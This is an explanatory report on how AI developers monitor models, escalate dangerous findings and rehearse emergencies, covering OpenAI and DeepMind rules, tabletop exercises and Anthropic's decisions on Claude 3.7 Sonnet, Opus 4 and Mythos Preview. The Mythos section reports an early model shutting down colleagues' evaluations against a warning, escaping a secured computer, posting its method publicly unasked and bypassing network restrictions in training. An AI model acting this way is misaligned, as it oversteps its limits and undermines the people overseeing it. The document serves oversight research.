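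### Time limits for stopping a model

OpenAI published much firmer rules in August 2026, after test agents broke into Hugging Face. The rules cover training, testing and other research work in which models use tools. Automated monitors check for behaviour such as unauthorised access or data theft, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting it. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

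Under the last rule, uncertainty about whether the model is dangerous is enough to trigger a pause, and the people on call do not first have to persuade the SAG or the chief executive. This comes fairly close to Mowshowitz's red button. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also halts it if the system itself fails. If every step took the maximum time allowed, about an hour would pass between the first sign of trouble and the halt, almost all of it spent on detection and human judgement.

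A live drill could easily test these limits, for example by sending a false alarm at three in the morning and timing the response. It might also show whether paging three teams at once makes each wait for another to act. But the rule applies to a model's behaviour under monitoring. If a tester gets a startling score on a biology test from a model doing exactly as she asked, no alarm goes off and she still has to go through the SAG.

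In September OpenAI added a procedure for telling the public about misbehaving models. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases involving other companies take longer. Employees who want a case made public and are overruled can go to senior leadership. The time targets apply only to disclosure, so they do not require anyone to contain the problem sooner.

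Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A framework to codify this was still in progress. OpenAI's procedure for discoveries is now spread across the Preparedness Framework, the governance framework, an unpublished plan and several announcements. A drill would be a good way to test whether staff can piece the procedure together from these sources.

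### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Testers set an alert threshold below each level, so that tests should flag a model before it reaches the level. Under the February 2025 version, an alert leads to a response plan. If the model is still far from the level, the plan may only call for more testing. If the available safeguards might not be enough, the plan may pause release or further development.

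Corporate governance bodies review and approve the plan, and the February text gives three internal councils as examples. A model that reaches a level can go on general release only after such a body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. A third version, in September 2025, extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

The early alert is probably the best feature of this design, because it gives people time to argue about the evidence before the answer becomes urgent. Giving the decision to a council also makes it less dependent on how one executive feels during a launch week. But a council has to meet before it can decide, and because the text names councils only as examples, outsiders can't tell which one would make the decision. Google DeepMind might usefully begin a drill by finding that out.

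### How outsiders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' published frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria and gives supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

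The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. To see what AI companies could already achieve, Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company had earned on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would score 54%. The gap between the median and this benchmark was widest in risk governance, which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight. The median there was 20%, and copying the best practices would raise it to 75%. This is somewhat encouraging because governance improvements such as deciding who may stop a training run don't require a scientific breakthrough.

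Few companies' written frameworks provided for an executive dedicated to managing risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the median score was zero. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. They left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, so an employee would struggle to find her escalation path in them.

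The study scored companies' written frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not reflect what the companies do. The scores therefore don't establish whether a company holds drills or how good they are. Anthropic also rewrote its framework in February 2026, after it was scored, and removed several commitments that a reader could have checked.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, combines public evidence with a survey of the companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The survey can cover practices that a company has never published. In July 2026 the index's reviewers graded the nine companies' safety frameworks from B- to F, with two companies failing. None of the index's six categories is devoted to emergency response, so the grades give little information about which companies have practised for an emergency.

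Only five of the nine companies completed the survey in 2026, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The previous year's form, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), had 34 questions, mostly multiple-choice, and companies could skip any of them. The institute asked companies not to share confidential information because it planned to publish the answers in full. In its written answer about outside testing before release, Anthropic referred to documents it had already published. A company that regards its drills as a security matter could complete the same form without revealing anything about them.

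## Published tabletop exercises on AI crises, and who sits at the table

Companies may keep their drills private, but think tanks, nonprofits and a few governments have published accounts of their tabletop exercises on AI emergencies. In most of these, participants play ministers or officials. They usually learn of the danger after people have died or computer systems have failed, when it is too late for the developer's own procedure to prevent the harm. A few exercises include a developer. In the most thoroughly documented of these, the people playing the developer tended to discuss safety at length but still release the model.

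### Exercises for governments

The largest published series is "Day After AGI", run by the American research organisation RAND. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. According to Rich Girven, who works on the series, RAND had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios by October 2025, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. Each exercise lasts two hours, so the average group had about 13 players.

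Players need no preparation. They typically act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the American president on security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis and they argue about what to recommend. In the second turn the crisis gets worse or moves in an unexpected direction, and they argue again. RAND sets the events 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

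*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months from spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents have spread through networks around the world and started taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

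The players' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help even more urgently, to lock down networks before the agents spread further. It is hard to mobilise against a country while asking for its cooperation, so the players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

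The players wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, to find out who owned the agents, whether the attack was an accident and how to fight back. Many pointed out that the people with the right skills mostly work for private companies, so the government might need an arrangement with AI developers. But nobody in these exercises played a developer, so they didn't test how one would respond to the government. A company designing its own drill could use the players' questions as injects. For example, an official might call to ask whether the agents belong to the company and request a copy of the model by evening. The employee who takes the call probably has no authority to hand over the weights, and would have to find out who does.

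In all four runs the players also wanted to shut down infected systems, but they doubted that the government could do this selectively or coordinate with the many companies involved. They wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, agreed before any crisis. Two groups considered how to use the public. Some players thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

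The mix of players varied a good deal between runs:

| Run | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Analysts made up 33 of the 50 players, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of people who had worked in government. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and its own analysts picked out the main issues from their notes. The findings are therefore best read as a list of what informed people wanted after two hours with the problem. The exercises could not show whether a back channel to China would work, for example, though the idea sounds sensible. RAND has proposed further runs in which players would already have some of the capabilities they asked for, which would be a better test.

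*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten later exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

The participants' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI merely made existing biological threats worse or fundamentally changed them. Testers at a developer face a similar question when deciding whether a model's help to a would-be attacker is "significant". The participants also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and about how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

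The participants' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, a natural choice for people who first hear of the virus after it has escaped. If the scenario had opened a year earlier, with a worrying test score at an AI company, the same people might have asked for something quite different, such as a right to see the score.

One RAND scenario comes much closer to a discovery by a developer. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise that opens with American intelligence reporting that China plans to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its AI has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support.

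The players had to judge whether the claim was true, although the company making it had an obvious interest in the answer. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims for itself. They disagreed about the rest, mostly because they feared different things. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Players who expected a lasting benefit from reaching AGI first favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual processes.

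Government officials may treat an alarming discovery as a reason to hurry rather than a reason to restrain the company. A developer's staff would need to consider this before deciding how to word their message to officials and whether to combine a warning with a request for help.

### Ministers who depend on the developer

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes three exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior European officials played cabinet members, using RAND's two-turn format.

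The scenario concerned FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and partly funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging an asset that ministers considered strategic. Ministers also had no reliable way of their own to evaluate the model and had to depend on the developer's voluntary account of its risks, which might be biased.

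In the second turn, a competing model appeared with equal abilities, few safety constraints and weights that anyone could download. The government could no longer limit the danger by pressuring one company. A developer could face the same problem in its own exercise, since withdrawing a model achieves less if a rival's open model can do the same things.

The officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, and concluded that governments should agree in advance on what triggers a crisis response. They also wanted independent technical staff and more regular information from developers. Public funding and purchasing could give them the leverage to obtain that information. They thought specific advice for the organisations most at risk would be more useful than broad public warnings or silence.

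Some of this follows from the scenario, in which the organisers made the state a sponsor of the developer, which helps explain why ministers felt torn. Still, the reliance on the company's own risk assessment is realistic. In an emergency, a minister might have to act on a risk report that a developer's staff wrote for their own leaders, so a company could usefully practise producing a short version in an hour.

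CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a longer exercise, a full-day session that the think tank held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. Participants came from government, universities and business. RAND has also included companies in an exercise using its "Day After" method. For *Strategic Information Warfare*, an earlier project on attacks against information systems, it brought together national security officials and representatives of the telecommunications and information systems industries. Including AI developers would therefore require no major change to the method.

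### Exercises that involve a developer

On April 8, 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran an exercise at a symposium in Washington. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants first received ambiguous intelligence suggesting that a frontier AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They later saw signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible discovery of AGI in China.

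This opening gave the players doubtful evidence to weigh. The institute lists roles for the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department, other parts of the American government, and foreign actors such as China, but does not mention anyone playing the laboratory. The players therefore had to work out from outside what had happened at the laboratory, as an intelligence problem. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. That may be true of governments, but the exercise as described could not test whether the laboratory had a plan.

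Real staff from AI companies took part in an exercise on a different subject in June 2024. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 experts to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for four hours. They came from American and foreign governments and from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, they simulated a cyberattack involving a critical AI system and practised sharing information between government and industry.

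CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, but an official said that the agency learned whom to contact at the companies when an AI incident happens, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. This result is modest but probably valuable, since employees can't escalate a problem outside the company if they don't know whom to contact. CISA planned to use the lessons in a playbook for AI security incidents. However, a company can more easily report an outside attack, where it is the victim, than a dangerous ability in its own model, because it may have to explain why it trained such a model.

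### The AI Futures Project's game

In another kind of exercise, players represent frontier developers, people who work on AI safety, several governments and the AI. One such game comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The player in charge of the AI draws its goals from a range that includes harmful ones, and a game can take six hours or more. According to the project's *About Us* page, organisations can ask to run the game themselves or have its creators run it.

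In one game that a participant described, the AI sought power while staying within certain ethical limits. The American developers' safety tests missed the power-seeking because they mainly checked for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided. The players running the developers had no alarming result to escalate, so even a perfect escalation path wouldn't have helped them.

The same game included a power struggle inside a developer, in which it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user request. Executives arguing about the right to stop training might easily overlook control of the system prompt. A developer could check in a few minutes which employees can change those instructions and whether anyone else would notice.

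These anecdotes come from a single session, and a session's outcome depends heavily on its assumptions. The participant had previously played a version in which an unusually cautious and competent American government led an international pause, and humanity won easily. In the later game China was the cautious country, but it had less leverage, and the AIs won easily. Two games can't establish which country would be better placed to arrange a pause, but they illustrate how much the outcome can depend on which government the organisers assume will be cautious.

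### What players did in the developer's seat

The fullest evidence about players in the role of a developer comes from Intelligence Rising, a game researchers created in Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. Most games outside conferences had 8 to 12 players.

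The players divide into four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can keep these choices secret. The facilitator then works out the consequences, sometimes by rolling dice.

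In the game, research gradually makes "radically transformative AI" possible, which would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. A team that develops it can deploy its system, and a dice roll then helps determine whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the game generally ends badly for everyone.

Players in the company teams spent a lot of time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, but they put most of their research capacity into making AI more capable and rushed to acquire the missing safety technologies as the final system approached. Some tried to get governments to pay for safety so that their company would not bear the cost alone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a Microsoft team that signs a treaty against advancing AI until the safety research is complete, then secretly keeps advancing it.

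In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team a chance to delay because of imminent safety concerns, but no team accepted. Overall, players portrayed the companies as less responsible than either the American or the Chinese government, especially near the end.

Many of these players already knew about the risks of AI. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and all the conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI is common. The players never delayed, though one might expect them to be more cautious than an ordinary executive. This suggests that competition in the game influenced them more than their beliefs about safety.

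Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that games often went better when players paused AI development before reaching the most advanced systems, although the researchers thought this might be less realistic. In almost every game, at least one team argued for safety, sometimes from about halfway through. The teams that refused to stop did so at the last step, when they were about to deploy a powerful system and feared that a rival would deploy one first. If real companies behave similarly, executives will find it easier to agree on the conditions for a pause months before a launch than during launch week.

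### How far the results apply to real executives

No team delayed in any of the 43 games, but three people facilitated all of them, using much the same rules and comparing notes. The results are therefore closer to repeated observations of one situation than to 43 separate trials. If the games had been independent and the choice to delay had come up in every one, the results would suggest, at 95% confidence, that teams delay in less than about 7% of such games.

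Some of the recklessness may come from the rules. Teams had formal victory conditions, and several often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waited might never find out whether waiting had been worthwhile. A real company expects to stay in business, so it can release a model later and still earn money from it, even if it loses some customers to a rival.

As in any exercise, players lose no real money, which should make it easier to delay. But they also suffer no harm if they destroy the world, which might encourage them to take risks, so it is hard to tell which way the lack of real stakes biases the results.

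Players may also be poor at imitating the people they represent. Someone playing the head of Alphabet might be copying its real chief executive or a film villain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American citizens struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. Many Western players were less comfortable playing Chinese officials or executives than Western ones, though it wasn't clear that the more comfortable players were more accurate.

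The game also leaves out most of a developer's internal procedure. A team usually has two or three people, who may discuss a decision but don't have to move it through a testing team, an advisory group and a board. The facilitator points out the danger and offers the option to delay, so nobody has to interpret a doubtful score or persuade a sceptical superior. Intelligence Rising can therefore show something about how competition affects a company that knows about a risk, but little about whether the warning would reach the right person.

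Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, resolved the players' actions and wrote the study. They filled in the documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games, although they also prepared reports for about a quarter of the clients. For the remaining games they probably relied more on memory, and people tend to remember the dramatic moments. Someone else led the sessions in which the facilitators compared their reflections, but this did not produce an independent record of play.

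Real companies have also accepted delays, which the teams in the game never did. OpenAI, for example, paused a training run in 2026. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's decision was about training, while the teams were deciding whether to release a system that could transform society. Still, the pause shows that competition doesn't always stop a developer from accepting a delay.

### Practice, exploration and experiment

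Whether these weaknesses matter depends on the purpose of the exercise. *Rehearsing the future*, an essay on tabletop exercises about global risks, argues that such exercises train people to make judgements under time pressure in a way that written strategies cannot. If the purpose is training, the players need to be the people who will make the decisions in a real emergency, but they don't have to be typical of anyone else. A well-run game among analysts could train the analysts very well without preparing a chief executive who didn't take part.

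Other exercises are meant to explore a problem. Girven says the aim of RAND's series is "not prediction but preparedness", which seems right for groups that draw up wish lists in two hours. One session may be enough to find a fault, such as a missing telephone number, even if the players aren't typical. Girven also describes the exercises as a growing body of empirical evidence about how people reason under uncertainty. That bigger claim would need a consistent record of what people decided and some way to separate the effects of the scenario, the facilitator and the players' backgrounds.

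The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, on AI and nuclear dangers, favours experimental wargames for gathering evidence about behaviour. An experiment on a developer's procedure might give 20 groups the same ambiguous test result halfway through a training run. The head of safety could pause the run alone in ten of the groups, but would need the chief executive's consent in the other ten. Independent observers would record how long each group took to decide and what evidence it asked for. If the groups with a lone decision-maker acted faster, the organisers could repeat the exercise with a false alarm to see whether those groups also stopped too often.

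A developer would learn more from this than from another open-ended game about an AI race, but the experiment would still need stand-ins, because a company has only one chief executive and cannot supply 20 independent subjects for that role. Managers from several companies would be a reasonable compromise, since they would know the commercial pressures from experience, though they would not be risking their own company's launch. The experiment could compare two procedures under fairly realistic conditions, and the company would then have to try the better one with its own leaders.

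### Exercises for a developer's own decision-makers

A limited search found no public account of an exercise in which a frontier developer's leaders respond to a dangerous capability in one of their models. As with the exercises Anthropic promised, this is only weak evidence that no such exercises take place. Axios described CISA's decision to withhold its scenario as standard practice for tabletop exercises, so a company might well hold one without announcing it.

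There is some evidence that AI companies have played games in private. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list an "AI company" as the client for four of the 43 Intelligence Rising games. One was a paid workshop for a client in the United States in May 2021. Two were for clients in Britain, in September 2021 and May 2023. The fourth was a paid workshop held remotely in April 2022. The list does not name the companies, and one may appear more than once.

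These games are the closest known equivalent to a developer's own exercise, but they were probably poor practice for discovering a dangerous capability. Intelligence Rising covers years of competition between countries and companies, so any senior executives who attended would have practised choosing a strategy rather than deciding within days how to respond to an unexpected score on a biology test. It is also unclear whether any of the players had the authority to stop a training run or delay a release.

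## Anthropic's decisions before release: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's leaders have faced a real discovery of this kind at least three times before a model's general release. In February 2025 a late test result delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2025 the company used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time when it launched Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In April 2026 it did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at hacking. No public account mentions a rehearsal for any of these decisions, so they are probably a fair test of how the written procedure works for people who haven't practised it.

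### The late result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, learned from a Slack message that senior members of the safety team feared Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people create biological weapons, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek profile published that May. The model was days from release. At the time, competitors were rushing out models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

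Five members of the frontier red team, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, were at a conference in California when they heard about the results of a controlled trial. According to the news site Hvylya, which summarised a TIME magazine investigation, they ran back to their hotel room, turned a bed on its side to make a desk and spent hours analysing the data. They still weren't sure whether the model was safe. Biosecurity experts from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, who were at the same event, helped them run further tests, and Amodei joined by video call.

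The staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei replied that they would not do a good job that way and told them to take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. According to TIME, Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

A single message took the warning to someone with the authority to decide, which is about as short as an escalation path can be. Amodei also accepted a delay with rivals close behind, which no team in Intelligence Rising ever did. This was partly luck, because the outside experts happened to be at the same conference and the chief executive was free to take the call. An organiser turning the episode into a drill could remove that luck by placing the experts on another continent and Amodei on a flight.

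The story also comes largely from Anthropic's own people, who have some interest in telling it. Booth describes nearly a dozen interviews with the company's executives and researchers in *Behind my first TIME cover*. The two published versions place the conference in different cities, Santa Cruz and Santa Clara, which hardly matters. More importantly, neither records how long it took for the result to reach Amodei after someone first saw it, which an after-action report would normally include.

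### What the trial left open

The alarming trial was probably one described in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the document that reports the new model's abilities and the tests Anthropic ran on it. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had a helpful-only version of the model. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

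Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average score of 80% with the model's help would indicate a need for ASL-3 safeguards, and that an average below 50% would suggest participants had got several key steps wrong. Outside participants averaged 50% with the model and 24% without it. Anthropic employees averaged 57% with it and 27% without. Both groups' averages with the model were in the range from 50% to 80%, and Anthropic had not decided in advance what a score in that range would mean. One employee who used the model scored 91%.

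Anthropic also looked at the ratio between the groups. Its risk analysis suggested that the risk would remain acceptable if a model made people up to 2.8 times as successful in a realistic trial, but would increase significantly if it made them five times as successful. The company applied a similar limit to this written exercise, where scores with the model were about 2.1 times as high, below that limit. But the trial could not have shown a fivefold gain, because unaided employees already scored 27% and even a perfect score would have been only 3.7 times as high (100 ÷ 27). A dry run of the analysis with invented scores could have exposed this problem before a release was pending.

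Another test, in which the model worked through the steps of obtaining a virus, was also inconclusive. The model scored 69.7%. Anthropic would have ruled out the need for ASL-3 below 50% and concluded that it was needed above 80%. The plans themselves were more reassuring, because every one, including the highest-scoring, contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Anthropic extended its formal procedure to suit the evidence. Normally a second team criticises the red team's capability report before it goes to the chief executive and the RSO. This time the two teams went through several rounds of criticism and revision, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. The chief executive and the RSO then decided that the existing ASL-2 safeguards were enough. Anthropic mentions the extra rounds in its description of this process, but not the delay.

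### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic warned in the same system card that its next model might well need ASL-3. Three months later it launched Claude Opus 4, which in internal tests had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model crossed the threshold. It said it might relax the safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. It did rule out the need for stronger protections.

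Anthropic called this decision proactive, meaning that its policy allowed it but did not require it. But the policy also treated doubtful cases as though the model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic probably had less choice than "proactive" suggests.

The decision was also easier because the safeguards were ready. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun implementing them for future models even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not require them. The February scare may have been an accidental rehearsal, although Anthropic had already published research on the main filter by then.

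That filter, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, is a set of AI systems that read questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably extract long chains of useful instructions, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. When someone finds one, staff can generate many similar examples and train a new filter on them. A live drill could time how long it takes to get from the outsider's report to a working filter.

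The security side had more than 100 controls. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that a thief would have to copy them slowly or cause an unusual burst of traffic, and either would make the theft easier to notice. Anthropic described this control as preliminary and said it still needed better defences against sophisticated insiders.

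Deciding to use a filter doesn't ensure that it runs everywhere. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, so the gap was probably less dangerous than the same fault in a public product would have been. A drill that takes very little effort can find this sort of fault. Someone tries every route by which people reach the model, sending a harmless prompt that should trigger the filter, and notes where it doesn't.

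### The first check on Mythos Preview

The first warning about Mythos Preview was vaguer than a test score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. Staff could previously use a new model internally as soon as tests during training looked acceptable, but this time Anthropic was worried enough to create the 24-hour check.

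The check was mainly meant to show whether the model might act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems. Specialists in security and model behaviour replayed a week of employees' real coding requests and looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests. They also pressed it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused. They combined their findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before the company lifted the block. Internal use began on February 24, the day version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect.

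Over the following weeks Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down everyone's similar evaluations despite a warning to be careful. In a test, an early version was told to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

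Anthropic had seen weaker signs of this during training. In about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got round network restrictions to download data that made its task easier, using the same technique as in the later escape. Staff found this concerning but could not tell whether it would carry over to real use. The company says it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first allowed internal use.

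Anthropic's own review gives several reasons why the check missed the worst behaviour. Much of that behaviour was rare and appeared only in long sessions, which the automated tests imitated badly. Restricting the model to a few testers kept it contained, but they tried fewer kinds of work. The 24-hour limit encouraged everyone to look for blatant failures. Amodei had objected to a 72-hour rush in 2025 for much the same reason, though the staff then had a specific result to explain, whereas in 2026 they were looking for problems that nobody had yet described.

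### How the hacking ability came to light

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom Anthropic pays to stress-test its models, was one of the first people to see Mythos's hacking abilities. According to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, he opened his laptop between events at a wedding in Bali one February evening, just after Anthropic had made the model available for internal review, and was staggered by what it could do.

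Standard tests were little help in measuring those abilities. Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking puzzles in one well-known set on each of ten attempts, so the set was too easy. A test based on the Firefox browser was more informative. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, although the test omitted some of the browser's usual defences. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, mentions 181 usable attacks on Firefox. He also cites Anthropic's report of thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old.

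Outside testers broadly agreed but found some limits. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the greatest improvement on attacks with many steps.

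### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to roughly 50 organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services took part, and Quartz also names Google and Cisco. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

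The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this, as Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote. The policy has no threshold for hacking, and catastrophic risks remained low according to the formal assessment, on which the RSO has the final word. The written procedure would therefore have allowed Anthropic to release the model. Anthropic writes only that "we decided" to restrict it, so it is unclear who made the decision, whether anyone objected or what other options they considered.

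The company monitored partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders often need to build an attack to prove that a flaw is real. It planned to block at least the clearly prohibited uses in any later general release of a model with strong hacking skills. Glasswing's safety therefore depended heavily on keeping everyone else out. By April 23 a group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model, reportedly by guessing its location, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A live drill in which staff tried to get in without permission might have prevented this.

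### How large the jump was

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many hacking tests and that its release had not led to disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review, combined about fifteen benchmarks to test whether the sceptics were right. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

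Part of the confusion came from testers using different versions of the model. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, but the version that partners received in April was much stronger.

The benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, heavily audited software that developers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

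Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were more than hype, and that with wide access, defenders would probably have had to fix software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. This finding supports Anthropic's caution, although the company could not have known in April how its model would compare with GPT-5.5 on tests that did not yet exist.

### What the policy required and what staff improvised

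| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Trial result in mid-February 2025 | Forecast in the previous model's system card, February 2025 | Strong general abilities in training; hacking ability apparent in testing by about late February 2026 |
| Time to decision | About ten days | About three months | 24 hours for the check before internal use; about six more weeks until the restricted release |
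| Who decided | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO, under the policy | Research leadership reviewed internal use; Anthropic does not name who restricted release |
| What the policy required | An argument that the model was far enough below the threshold | ASL-3 safeguards, if Anthropic could not make that argument | An updated risk analysis, but no limit on access |
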